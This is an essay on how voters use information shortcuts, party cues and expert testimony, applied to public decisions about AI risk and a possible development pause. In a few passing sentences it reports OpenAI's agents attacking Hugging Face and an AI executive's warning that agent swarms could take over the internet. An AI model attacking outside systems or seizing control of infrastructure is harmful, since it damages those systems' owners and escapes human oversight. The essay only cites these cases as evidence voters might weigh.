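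Lupia asked voters leaving the polls which measures would do each of four things, such as give good drivers a discount or limit lawyers' fees, and where the insurance industry stood on each measure. He then compared three groups: voters who knew a good deal about the measures and also knew the industry's position, voters who knew little except the industry's position, and voters who knew neither. The table shows how far each of the two poorly informed groups was from the well-informed group, in percentage points. The Los Angeles Times article *Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored* lists the measures' sponsors.

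| Measure | Sponsor | Gap for voters who knew the industry's position | Gap for voters who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | Trial lawyers | 0.5 | 27.8 |
| Proposition 101 | A state legislator and an insurance executive | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Proposition 103 | Ralph Nader, a consumer campaigner | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| Proposition 104 | Insurance industry | 0 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | Insurance industry | 2.0 | 34.8 |

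Poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like the well informed. Among those who didn't know it, support for Nader's plan, Proposition 103, differed from that of the well informed by almost 50 points. The plan passed with only 51% of the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Public's Enthusiasm Over Prop. 103 Passage Has Risen, Poll Finds*, so knowledge of the industry's position may have decided the result.

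The match is less exact than it looks, because Lupia's test was easy to pass. Voters could earn one mark for each measure on each of the four questions, and needed 10 of the 20 to count as well informed. The right answer was "no" for 13 of the 20, and Lupia counted a blank as a "no", so a voter who answered nothing could have scored 13. More than half of people guessing sensibly would have passed. A stricter method adds a mark for each measure a voter rightly names and subtracts one for each wrongly named. Under that method, voters who knew only the industry's position differ from the well informed by 3 to 8 points, and those who lacked both kinds of knowledge differ by 11 to 36. The shortcut still helped a great deal, but it didn't fully replace knowledge.

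The well-informed group may also be the wrong standard. Lupia tested whether its members knew what the measures would do, but not whether they knew which would lower premiums. By his original scoring, people who passed the test without knowing the industry's position voted up to 26 points differently from those who passed and did know it, so the shortcut influenced knowledgeable voters too. Many Californians may have just wanted to vote against insurers. *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests*, published in the Los Angeles Times after the election, said they hated insurers even more than lawyers. Voting against insurers makes sense if insurers gain whatever drivers lose, but it would mislead voters about any reform that helped both.

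### When to believe a speaker

Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins then asked when people can learn from others at all. Their 1998 book, *The Democratic Dilemma*, starts from a modest idea of competence, in which a voter is competent if she makes the same choice she would have made with more information. This is close to what informed opinion means here. Lupia (2004) sets out the theory in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*.

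Lupia and McCubbins model a speaker who tells a voter that a policy is better or worse than leaving things alone, and who may be lying. They prove that if nothing outside the conversation discourages lying, the voter will believe the speaker only if she thinks the speaker knows something she doesn't and is more likely than not to want the same result as she does. In the model, a knowledgeable speaker who shares the voter's interests tells the truth, and one whose interests conflict with hers lies.

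Suppose a voter is 60% confident that a two-year pause in AI development would do good, and a speaker who knows the answer tells her that it would do harm. Let b be her confidence in the pause and c the chance that the speaker is on her side. Her new confidence is

b × (1 − c) / [b × (1 − c) + (1 − b) × c]

If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the speaker is on her side, her confidence in the pause falls to 27%. If she thinks the chance is 55%, her confidence falls only to 55%, so she still favours the pause. If wrongly supporting the pause would be as bad as wrongly opposing it, she should change her mind only if she trusts the speaker more than her own opinion. A voter with no opinion needs to trust the speaker only slightly to be persuaded, so the least informed people are the easiest both to help and to mislead.

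Three outside conditions can make a speaker believable even to a voter who distrusts them:

- The speaker pays a penalty for lying.
- Somebody may check the statement and expose a lie.
- The speaker has to spend money or effort to be heard, and the voter can see it.

A company that lies to a federal investigator, for example, risks prosecution, while one that exaggerates in a television advertisement usually doesn't. A voter can therefore more readily believe what a company tells an investigator than what it says in an advertisement, even if she thinks equally badly of the company in both cases.

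The third condition explains how Californians could learn from insurers they disliked. A company that spends millions of dollars fighting a measure almost certainly wants it to fail. Without such spending, voters couldn't rely on doing the opposite of what an opponent recommends, because the opponent could then recommend the reverse of what it wants. Lupia therefore recommends publicising endorsements and making it easier to "follow the money".

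Lupia and McCubbins tested their theory in a laboratory by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser recommended heads or tails. The experimenters rolled hidden dice to decide whether the adviser had seen the coin and whether the adviser earned money when the guesser was right or when the guesser was wrong. In some rounds they added penalties for lying or a chance that the guesser would learn the truth. They also surveyed 1,464 people by telephone about spending more on prisons. They told about four in five that a talk-show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed the idea, and mentioned no host to the rest. Lupia concluded that a speaker's persuasiveness depends on how much listeners think he knows and how often they think they agree with him, and that a shared ideology matters only because it affects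 those two beliefs.

A voter can meet all these conditions and still be wrong, because they concern her beliefs about the speaker. If she believes a speaker who secretly wants the opposite of what she wants, she will confidently vote against her own interests. Lupia's earlier doctoral research, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), showed that sensible voters without credible guides can choose the result they like least, and that wealthy interests can exploit this.

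### Where shortcuts fail

McCubbins later found a reason for doubt. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 San Diego voters in November 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to generate half of their power from renewable sources by 2025. The utilities opposed it, and voters who knew this voted much like those who knew basic facts about the measure, as Lupia would have predicted.

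But Burnett and his colleagues also asked the voters whether they wanted a lot more renewable energy even if electricity cost more. Most people voted in line with their answer, and knowing the facts or the utilities' position made no difference to how often they did so. Lupia had only compared groups of voters, and assumed that the better informed were better at getting what they wanted. The San Diego result gives some reason to doubt that, though one general question about energy is a crude measure of what people want. For example, a supporter of renewable power might have studied Proposition 7 closely and voted against it because it was badly drafted.

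A broader way to test shortcuts is to compare real votes with simulations of how people would have voted if they were informed, as Bartels and Althaus did. Ahlstrom-Vij points out in *Political Knowledge* that the two would match if shortcuts fully made up for ignorance. In simulations of six Canadian elections, better knowledge would probably have changed one result, and in six Swedish elections it would have changed two. His own simulation of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union shifted the vote by 4.3 percentage points. Like Bartels's estimates, these may overstate the effect of knowledge, but they are still fairly small, which suggests that shortcuts make up for much of voters' ignorance in elections with familiar parties, though voters deciding about AI have weaker shortcuts to rely on.

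Shortcuts may also help knowledgeable voters while misleading novices. The political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk ran mock presidential campaigns on computers and recorded which information each participant looked up. Their 2001 paper, *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, counted a vote as correct if it was the one the person would have cast with full information. Nearly everyone used shortcuts such as party labels, endorsements and opinion polls, which made politically knowledgeable people more likely to vote correctly and novices less likely. One explanation is that using a shortcut well takes some knowledge. A trade union's endorsement helps only if the voter knows what the union wants, and a novice might draw the opposite conclusion from it.

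Kuklinski and Quirk object in *Reconsidering the Rational Public* that people often use shortcuts automatically, without considering whether they suit the decision. For example, in an experiment published in 1994, Kuklinski and Norman Hurley showed black Americans a statement that black people should rely more on themselves, and attributed it to different politicians. Participants agreed more when they thought it came from Jesse Jackson or Clarence Thomas, who are both black, than from two white politicians. Jackson and Thomas disagree about nearly everything in politics, so the speaker's race was a poor guide to what the statement meant.

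Critics also think that American politics gives voters much less help than champions of shortcuts suppose, as Kuklinski (2001) notes in *The Political Environment and Citizen Competence*. In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues found that many Americans were confidently wrong about welfare, and that this confidence made it harder to teach them the facts. In the Lupia and McCubbins model, a confidently wrong voter, such as one who is sure that a pause would switch off existing chatbots, has a high b, so only a speaker she trusts even more could change her mind.

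### Following the party

Americans use the party label more than any other information shortcut, and several experiments have tested how far people will follow it. For *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen had students read either a generous welfare plan or a harsh one. When he didn't mention parties, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the harsh one. When he told students which party supported the plan, they sided with their own party, even if that meant liberals backing the harsh plan. They had read the details, so they weren't using the party to fill a gap in their knowledge. Most also said the details had mattered more to them than the party.

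Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope reached a similar result in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). They chose issues on which Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions, then told some respondents about his liberal position and others about his conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held, and people who knew little about politics were among those who moved most.

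Following a party against one's first opinion can be reasonable. A Republican who knows nothing about a welfare plan might assume that Republican legislators have studied it and want what she wants. The better test of her choice is whether she would keep the opinion after studying the plan herself. John Bullock's experiments in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) are more reassuring, because a substantial description of a policy affected people's opinions at least as much as their party's position did. He suggests that voters usually follow the party because they seldom know much about the policy.

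### What the parties signal about AI

A party could guide voters on AI only if it took a clear position and its supporters trusted it on the subject. In September 2026, 39% of American adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Among each party's own supporters, about half thought their side would handle AI better and roughly three in ten chose neither, according to the Los Angeles Times. In Lupia and McCubbins's theory, listeners must believe that a speaker both knows enough and wants the right result in order to be persuaded. Many people in both parties seem to doubt at least one of these about their own politicians on AI.

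The parties' positions are also unclear. President Trump opposes a slowdown and some Democrats want a pause, yet most Republicans think AI is developing too fast. About eight in ten adults want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, with similar shares among both parties' supporters. Partisans differ more over protecting the environment and competing with other countries. Republicans who worry about the pace of AI may not know the president's view, may disagree with it, or may not want the government to intervene. Only 31% of adults approve of how he is dealing with AI, so many would not take his opinion as a guide.

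Party leaders might not know much about AI either. Lupia observes that legislators face hundreds or thousands of bills and rely on shortcuts for most of them, leaving the details to committees, civil servants and experts. A voter who follows a party on AI may be following a few committee members or lobbyists she has never heard of.

Voters usually have few outside reasons to trust a politician's promise about AI. The only penalty for breaking it comes at the next election, and it is harder to check whether a safety law is working than to check a tax cut. Voters can more easily see a politician's effort. Stephanie Stewart, the Utah science teacher, told the Associated Press that Democrats would claim to do better on AI but that she wouldn't believe it until she saw somebody act. Introducing a bill requires little sacrifice from a legislator, so a voter in her position would learn more from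 one who defied the party's leaders or turned down donations.

Voters could use donations as a cue, an approach that worked in California, where they could see what the insurers opposed. This is harder with AI because companies fund both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million, opposes strict state regulation. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. A voter who wanted to oppose the AI industry would have to choose which company to oppose, and could not learn the two groups' positions from their names.

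Anthropic's spending is also hard to interpret. The $20 million shows that the company cares about the result, but not why. It may fear the dangers that Amodei describes, or it may expect rules to hurt its rivals more than itself. The insurers' motives were easier to guess, since higher premiums plainly helped them and hurt drivers. If a voter can't tell whether a company's interests match her own, learning which side it funds won't help her much.

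### Voting without a party to follow

Evidence can influence voters more when party signals are weak. A Republican who hears about OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face doesn't yet have to choose between the news and her party, and Bullock's experiments suggest she would use the information. A strong party position on AI could prevent some of this learning, and if the party were wrong, millions of voters would make the same mistake.

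But people without a trusted party have to find someone else to trust, and AI experts contradict each other. In California, voters who lacked the crucial fact differed from well-informed voters by up to 49 points on a measure that would affect their own bills. The parties' weakness on AI could leave many Americans in the same position, especially novices, since Lau and Redlawsk found that shortcuts harmed them.

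Most Americans will never vote directly on the pace of AI. They will vote for a party because of prices, taxes or abortion, and will get its AI policy along with the rest. A voter who trusts neither party on AI can still vote for one of them, so legislators have little to fear from her distrust unless she would switch parties over it.

Where states hold referendums on AI, uncertain voters may tend to vote no. In San Diego, supporters of renewable energy voted against Proposition 7, a renewable energy measure, far more often than opponents of renewable energy voted for it. The political scientists Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan call this a "defensive no", a way for voters to protect themselves from a complicated proposal. In a referendum on pausing AI development, this tendency would help companies keep building. But if a ban on superintelligence were already in force and the referendum asked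 whether to lift it, the same caution would help keep the ban in place.

Party signals could also become clearer much faster than public knowledge grows. If Congress imposed a slowdown over the president's objections, leaders on each side would explain their positions every week, and many supporters who now share the same worries might divide. Pollsters could estimate the effect in advance by telling randomly chosen respondents that Republican or Democratic leaders favour a pause, and giving half of each group a page of evidence as well. They could then compare the answers with those of people given neither the party cue nor the evidence. If the evidence mattered as much as it did in Bullock's experiments, voters could keep learning about AI after the parties had taken sides. If it mattered less, advocates of public learning would have good reason to explain the evidence before the parties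 take sides.

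## Choosing whom to believe when AI experts disagree

Voters who trust neither party on AI can turn to scientists, but some of the leading ones contradict each other. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, and Bengio signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. LeCun dismisses the fear of extinction and expects engineers to keep advanced AI under control. Most voters can't check the scientists' reasoning, so they have to decide whom to believe, if anyone.

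### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a harder version, in which two apparent experts contradict each other and the listener knows too little to judge between them. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert must be blind. Goldman disagreed, and listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use:

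- the arguments that each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each one
- credentials, and what other experts think of each one's competence
- interests and biases
- track records

Goldman thought this evidence would often be too weak to settle the matter. Anderson (2011) is more confident. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whom to trust. Anderson ranks speakers by expertise, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to leaders of the field in question. The layperson then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as misleading statistics, and checks whether the speaker answers criticism.

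Anderson tried her method on climate change, using only the first results of a web search and the pages they linked to. These led to a survey of published climate research in which 75% of the papers accepted human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. Many Americans still doubted the scientists. Anderson thinks these Americans were able to find out whom to believe but were not disposed to, which she blames on irresponsible news media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings clash with their values.

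Climate change was an easy case because the experts agreed. When experts disagree, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and, as its title suggests, recommends giving up on the problem as Goldman posed it. Voters can't give it up so easily, because companies will keep building AI while voters wait for a consensus.

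### Judging the arguments

Goldman separates claims that only experts can check from claims that anyone can check. Few voters could say whether a new training method will make a model more obedient, but anyone can confirm that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Only experts can check most of the important steps in an expert's argument.

A layperson can still learn something from how the experts argue. Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more, even if the listener can't follow the rebuttals. He warns against being impressed by speed and polish, because skilled debaters can have both without knowing much.

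Anderson gives an example in which someone claims that no fossils exist of animals in transition between species. A fossil expert describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, and the first speaker repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that the first speaker hasn't answered the expert.

Bengio and LeCun, each with a partner, argued opposite sides of a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. About two thirds of the audience thought AI research posed an existential threat before the debate, and slightly fewer thought so afterward. Both sides answered their opponents, so Goldman's test produces no clear winner. The test is more useful for judging weaker speakers, such as a commentator who keeps saying that a slowdown would switch off ChatGPT after several people have explained that it wouldn't.

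### Counting experts and checking credentials

Counting the experts on each side works only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even though each of them is as reliable as he is.

He makes the point with probabilities. Suppose that X and Y both believe that AI is dangerous. The strength of this evidence is

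[P(X believes it if true) / P(X believes it if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X if true) / P(Y agrees with X if false)]

Suppose expert X is twice as likely to believe in a danger when it is real as when it is not. Learning that X believes in it should double a listener's odds, which raises a probability of 10% to about 18%. If expert Y judges independently and is equally reliable, Y's agreement doubles the odds again and raises the probability to about 31%. But if Y copies X nine times out of ten whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement is just as likely when X is wrong, so it adds nothing.

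The philosopher David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that an opinion can add weight to a view even when it depends on someone else's opinion. One reason is that people may have chosen carefully whom to follow. If a hundred good engineers all defer to the same colleague on bridges, their choice is evidence that the colleague understands bridges.

Hinton and Bengio reached their views only partly independently. Both became much more worried in 2023, after years of thinking that the danger was distant, which suggests that they reconsidered the evidence. But they are old colleagues who were reacting to the same new chatbots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers. The survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance of catastrophe has the same weakness, since many of those researchers will have heard the same few arguments. The survey still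 shows that LeCun's confidence is not the general view in his field.

All three men stand on the top rung of Anderson's ladder, so a voter can't choose between them by credentials. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but for his work on neural networks, not his forecasts. There is no established science of AI catastrophe for anyone to lead, and Field's survey found that many AI specialists barely knew the main arguments about it. The ladder is more useful for ruling people out. Prince Harry's signature on the Statement on Superintelligence is not evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous, although it may count as a small part of the public's buy-in.

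### Interests, and warnings from people who sell AI

If one expert has a reason to mislead and the other has none, Goldman thinks a layperson with nothing else to go on should trust the second. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The researchers need not have lied, since interests can also distort an honest person's judgment.

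LeCun worked for Meta for about twelve years and then left to start an AI company. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Comparing their interests therefore favours Hinton somewhat, though people can also enjoy the attention that a warning brings. Bengio has founded a nonprofit that works on safer AI, and it will probably raise more money if people are afraid. Goldman worries most about a bias shared by a whole field, because a layperson who asks a second expert will get the same biased answer. AI safety researchers have a reason to exaggerate the danger when they apply for grants, and researchers who build AI have a reason to play it down.

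Warnings from company leaders are harder to interpret. Courts sometimes admit second-hand reports of a statement that damaged the person who made it, because people seldom invent such things. Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over the internet may deserve some credence for the same reason, since it may frighten his customers and attract regulators. But the warning also advertises how powerful the technology is, and a large company can afford rules that would ruin a small competitor. Karpf noticed that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic.

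The formula for agreement among experts also works here. A voter can ask how much more likely the leader would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it weren't. Suppose the leader would warn the public 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings also help the company. The warning then raises the odds of danger by half, so a voter who thought the danger 10% likely should move to only about 14%. If the leader would give a false alarm only 10% of the time, the same voter should move to 50%.

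Voters should look for warnings that would be foolish to give if they were false. A company that abandoned a profitable model because of its own test results would be giving such a warning. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new model for research is weaker evidence because the company gives up much less. Voters should also judge the danger and the remedy separately. Someone can accept the account of the risk given by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and still suspect that the regulations he prefers would suit Anthropic better than the public. His motives don't make his account false, but they do mean that his word counts for less and that voters need evidence from people outside the company.

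Laypeople don't seem to give much weight to experts' conflicts of interest. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025), 320 people in three experiments read short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another disputed it. Readers trusted the first scientist more when the critic worked in an unrelated field. Whether the critic had a conflict of interest mattered much less. Students rated the first scientist's trustworthiness at 6.3 out of 10 when the critic had a conflict and 6.1 when the critic had none, and the conflict made little difference in the other two samples. Readers may have missed it, since the articles were about 50 words long and mentioned it only in the critic's job description.

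Johnson (2022), in *An Audience-Centered Analysis of Cues to Which Group of Disputing Scientists*, asked 534 Americans to rate 22 signs that one group of scientists is more credible than another. Respondents rated the quality of the research and the scientists' degrees and experience highest. They rated the chance to win promotion, sell a patent or start a business among the least reliable, although people in Johnson's earlier focus groups had stressed financial stakes. If voters judge AI experts the same way, a large shareholding will do little to reduce their trust in a well-qualified researcher.

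### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Few people can predict the next solar eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. An expert whose predictions keep coming true must know something the rest of us don't.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all spent years on neural networks when most AI researchers thought them a dead end, and they turned out to be right. Their predictions about what AI would do next are less impressive. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn, for example, that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering questions about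 this correctly. Hinton expected too much of AI and LeCun too little, so these cases alone give a voter no reason to trust one over the other.

Forecasters with measured records might be better guides. Most of the sceptics in Rosenberg's 2023 project were superforecasters, which seems to favour the sceptics, but superforecasters earned their records mainly on questions settled within a year or so, and that skill may not carry over to predicting a new technology over many decades. Nobody can have a track record on human extinction. The nearest substitute would be a list of dated predictions about smaller events, such as an AI system breaking out of a test, that voters could check as the dates passed. Johnson's respondents might not have used such a list, since they didn't put past accuracy among the three best signs of credibility on any of his measures.

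### How people react to a dispute

When experts disagree, some people blame the experts. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, asked 342 Americans about expert forecasts on subjects such as crime, health and the economy. People who had little education, or who said they knew little about a subject, tended to blame disagreement on incompetence. Those who said they knew more tended to suspect bias. The best-educated people and those who did best on reasoning tests were the most likely to attribute disagreement to the complexity and randomness of the world. This suggests that someone who has read a few articles about AI may be more likely than a complete newcomer to conclude that one side is biased.

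People also confuse different causes of disagreement. *Lay Americans' views of why scientists disagree with each other* (2018) reports a survey experiment in which 453 Americans didn't distinguish scientists' interests from their values, or their competence from their choice of methods. Hinton and LeCun could disagree partly because one of them minds a small chance of disaster more than the other. Listeners who can't separate values from interests may take that difference as evidence of corruption.

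*How people decide who is correct when groups of scientists disagree* (2024) reports an experiment with 3,150 Americans in which the majority position was among the four most influential of seven cues for choosing a side. The other three were replication by other scientists, the quality of the information, and experience. The cues had the most effect on a dispute about dark matter and the least on one about marijuana. They may come to have less effect on disputes about AI as more people form opinions about it.

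But people can accept the majority's verdict without changing their attitudes. In an earlier study of "counting votes", Johnson showed 2,600 Americans an article about a scientific dispute, varying the split between the two sides from 100–0 to 50–50 to 0–100. The split had a small effect on how much agreement readers perceived, and an even smaller one on their views of the topic or of science.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) found that a message about the consensus corrected many people's estimates of how far scientists agree, but only slightly strengthened their belief in climate change. The message did not directly increase their support for public action. Campaigners on AI have a weaker message, because AI experts don't agree to the same extent as climate scientists, 97% of whom say humans are causing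 climate change.

*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment in which even modest scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policy. If the same is true of AI, a few eminent sceptics could weaken support for a slowdown even if most researchers wanted one.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the most direct evidence on AI, from a poll that its organisers call small and scrappy. About 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or a severe loss of human power. Each then read one of eleven arguments and estimated the chance again. About 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average rose by 1.3 percentage points.

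The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising estimates, although campaigners use it constantly. It mentioned experts who gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but participants had begun with a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24%. A reader of the results suggested that some participants may have moved towards the experts' figure. If so, the argument failed to raise their estimates because it told them that experts' estimates were lower, and those who trust experts more than their own guesses were right to lower theirs.

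The explanation is plausible but untested. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking could be due to chance. Participants also found a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music, more compelling than most of the real arguments. A better test would show three groups of readers the same appeal to experts, with a figure of 5%, a figure of 25%, or no figure. If the explanation is right, the 25% figure would raise readers' estimates and the 5% figure would lower them.

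An earlier round of the same poll, with 40 people, listed counterarguments under each argument. In that round, 21 participants lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Participants may have responded more to the presence of an objection than to its quality, which is worrying for anyone who hopes voters will weigh both sides.

### Combining the experts' estimates

A layperson who can't decide which expert to believe can still combine the experts' opinions. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%, which are close to the final medians of Rosenberg's two groups. The simple average is about 10%.

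Another method is to average the odds geometrically. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 0.1% becomes 0.001 and 20% becomes 0.25. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives 0.0158, which converts back to a probability of about 1.6%. The two methods give results that differ by a factor of more than six, although they start from the same opinions.

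| Two experts' estimates | Plain average | Geometric average of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 12.5% | 10.3% |
| 0.1% and 20% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 0.001% and 20% | 10% | 0.16% |

The plain average depends mostly on the higher estimate, so it hardly matters whether the sceptic says one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. The geometric average does reflect that difference, but an overconfident sceptic can decide the result. If one expert says the chance is exactly zero, the geometric average is zero whatever anyone else thinks.

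Geometric averaging also has the advantage of giving the same result whether the layperson combines the experts' estimates before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose that both experts learn of an alarming test result that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. Geometric averaging gives about 14% in either order. Plain averaging gives 36% if the experts revise their estimates before the layperson combines them, and 53% if the layperson combines them first and then adjusts the result.

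The choice of average should depend on why the experts disagree. If both are reading the same evidence imprecisely, geometric averaging is reasonable. If one of them is right about how the world works and the layperson can't tell which, the plain average is correct, because the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. Rosenberg's groups seem closer to the second case, because they started from different historical comparisons, which are hard to treat as imprecise readings of the same evidence.

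Either way, the layperson has learned something without choosing between Hinton and LeCun. Even 1.6% is far above the risk that people accept from aeroplanes or power stations, and catastrophe is not the most likely outcome under either figure. LeCun's reassurance also depends on predictions that voters can check against events, such as his view that today's kind of language model will not lead to human-level intelligence. If those predictions fail, voters can give his reassurance less weight.

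### Whether disagreement justifies caution

Some people conclude that a government should be cautious for as long as experts disagree. They argue that a needless slowdown would set progress back some years, whereas if the worriers are right, we could lose everything by carrying on, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Huemer draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks a government should not use force until it has clear grounds to expect a benefit.

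Expert disagreement matters mainly because it keeps the estimated chance of catastrophe from being negligible. If a pause would remove a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile at a 10% chance of catastrophe if the catastrophe would be at least about 100 times as bad as the pause, and at a 1.6% chance if it would be at least about 640 times as bad. Many people would judge human extinction to be at least that much worse than a pause.

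Critics reply that this reasoning would justify caution about almost anything, because you can always find someone who predicts disaster. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few people went to court to stop it, fearing that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. If a few objectors and an enormous possible loss were enough to stop a project, the collider would never have run.

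A layperson can see how the fear of AI differs from the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Physicists who examined the collider fear rejected it almost unanimously, for a reason anyone can follow: cosmic rays have struck the Earth with greater energy for billions of years without harm. AI researchers have no comparable reassurance, and a large share of them take the danger seriously. The argument for caution therefore requires a substantial number of informed people who remain worried after hearing the replies. Laypeople must still judge who is informed, but it is much easier to see that a serious minority exists than to work out whether it is right.

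A stronger objection is that caution has dangers too. Trump expects China to gain from an American slowdown, and if he is right, the United States might never regain its lead. The deaths of patients waiting for a medicine that AI would have discovered are also irreversible. The argument from unequal stakes therefore depends on how likely and how bad these outcomes are, and experts disagree about that as well.

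These objections are strongest against expensive measures. Outside testing of new models costs little compared with a ban, and it would make sense even to someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was well under 1%. Justifying a permanent ban would require much more confidence that the danger is large and that the ban would work.

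## Organisations and tools that inform the public about AI

Voters who can't settle the dispute between Hinton and LeCun could still learn whether a particular AI system has done something dangerous if someone they trust examined it and told them. An intermediary is a person or organisation that examines an issue and reports on it to people who can't examine it themselves. Government testers, independent researchers, panels of scientists and auditors can all do this for AI, and many people also ask chatbots. The theory of how busy citizens could rely on such help began with a study of the American Congress.

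### Citizens who wait for an alarm

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued that Congress had chosen an efficient way to supervise the federal bureaucracy, a duty it seemed to neglect. If members patrolled the agencies like police, they would spend much of their time on decisions that broke no rules, and they would probably miss violations because they could inspect only a small sample. Congress instead relies on "fire alarms". It writes procedures into law, such as compulsory public hearings, that help people with a grievance to complain, and it acts when they do.

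Zaller (2003), in *A New Standard of News Quality*, applied the idea to journalism. Since the early twentieth century, critics have expected the news to tell citizens enough to form an opinion on every major issue. Zaller thinks this asks too much, especially of the people who swing elections. Well-informed voters mostly stay loyal to one party, so the least informed account for a disproportionate share of the change between elections. If the news became more demanding, these voters might tune out and learn even less. He wants mass news to work like a burglar alarm. Journalists would cover a few important problems intensely and entertainingly, give the parties and interest groups room to disagree, and otherwise not demand people's attention.

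The news reader Zaller has in mind is Michael Schudson's "monitorial citizen". Schudson compares this citizen to parents watching small children at a swimming pool, who look idle but are ready to act if a child gets into trouble. Such a citizen would notice a serious AI incident and ask what legislators were doing about it, but would not spend 20 hours studying AI risk.

Bennett (2003) replies in *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing* that the news already works this way, with poor results. In the early 1990s American news programmes carried more and more stories about violent crime while the murder rate was falling. Politicians responded with "three strikes" laws, which sent large numbers of people to prison, often for minor offences. Zaller's scheme has nobody to check for false alarms and no penalty for raising one. Bennett also cites research in which people who had given up on the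 news blamed its negative and sensational tone.

He also points out that some real problems never set off an alarm. Like Hayes, he thinks journalists depend on public conflict for their stories, and he adds that they may not pursue a problem that is complicated or expensive to investigate. An AI company that discovered a dangerous fault in an unreleased model might be the only party that knew, and if it kept quiet, journalists would have no conflict to report.

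When a tester checks AI models for danger, the chance that an unflagged model is dangerous matters as much as the number of false alarms. Suppose a tester examines 2,000 new models, 100 of them dangerous, and flags 90% of the dangerous ones and, wrongly, 10% of the safe ones. It would raise 280 alarms, 90 real and 190 false. Voters might tire of the false alarms, but they could rely on the lack of an alarm, since only 10 of the 1,720 unflagged models, about 1 in 170, would be dangerous.

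If companies show the tester only half their models, chosen at random, 55 of the 1,860 models without a flag are dangerous, or about 1 in 34. Someone who sees no flag on a model learns very little, because the chance that it was dangerous was only 1 in 20 to begin with. If companies instead choose which models to show and hold back the worrying ones, the public learns even less from the absence of a flag.

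An intermediary therefore needs access to the models and records, enough competence to find what is wrong, and enough independence to publish findings that its funders or hosts dislike. Enough people must also hear the alarm and believe it. Zaller's standard does not cover all of these requirements, because he sets aside the accuracy and independence of the news.

### A government tester

Britain's AI Security Institute is among the largest and best-funded government bodies that test AI for catastrophic risks. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its government funding at £360 million. The institute gives its yearly budget as £66 million, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year.

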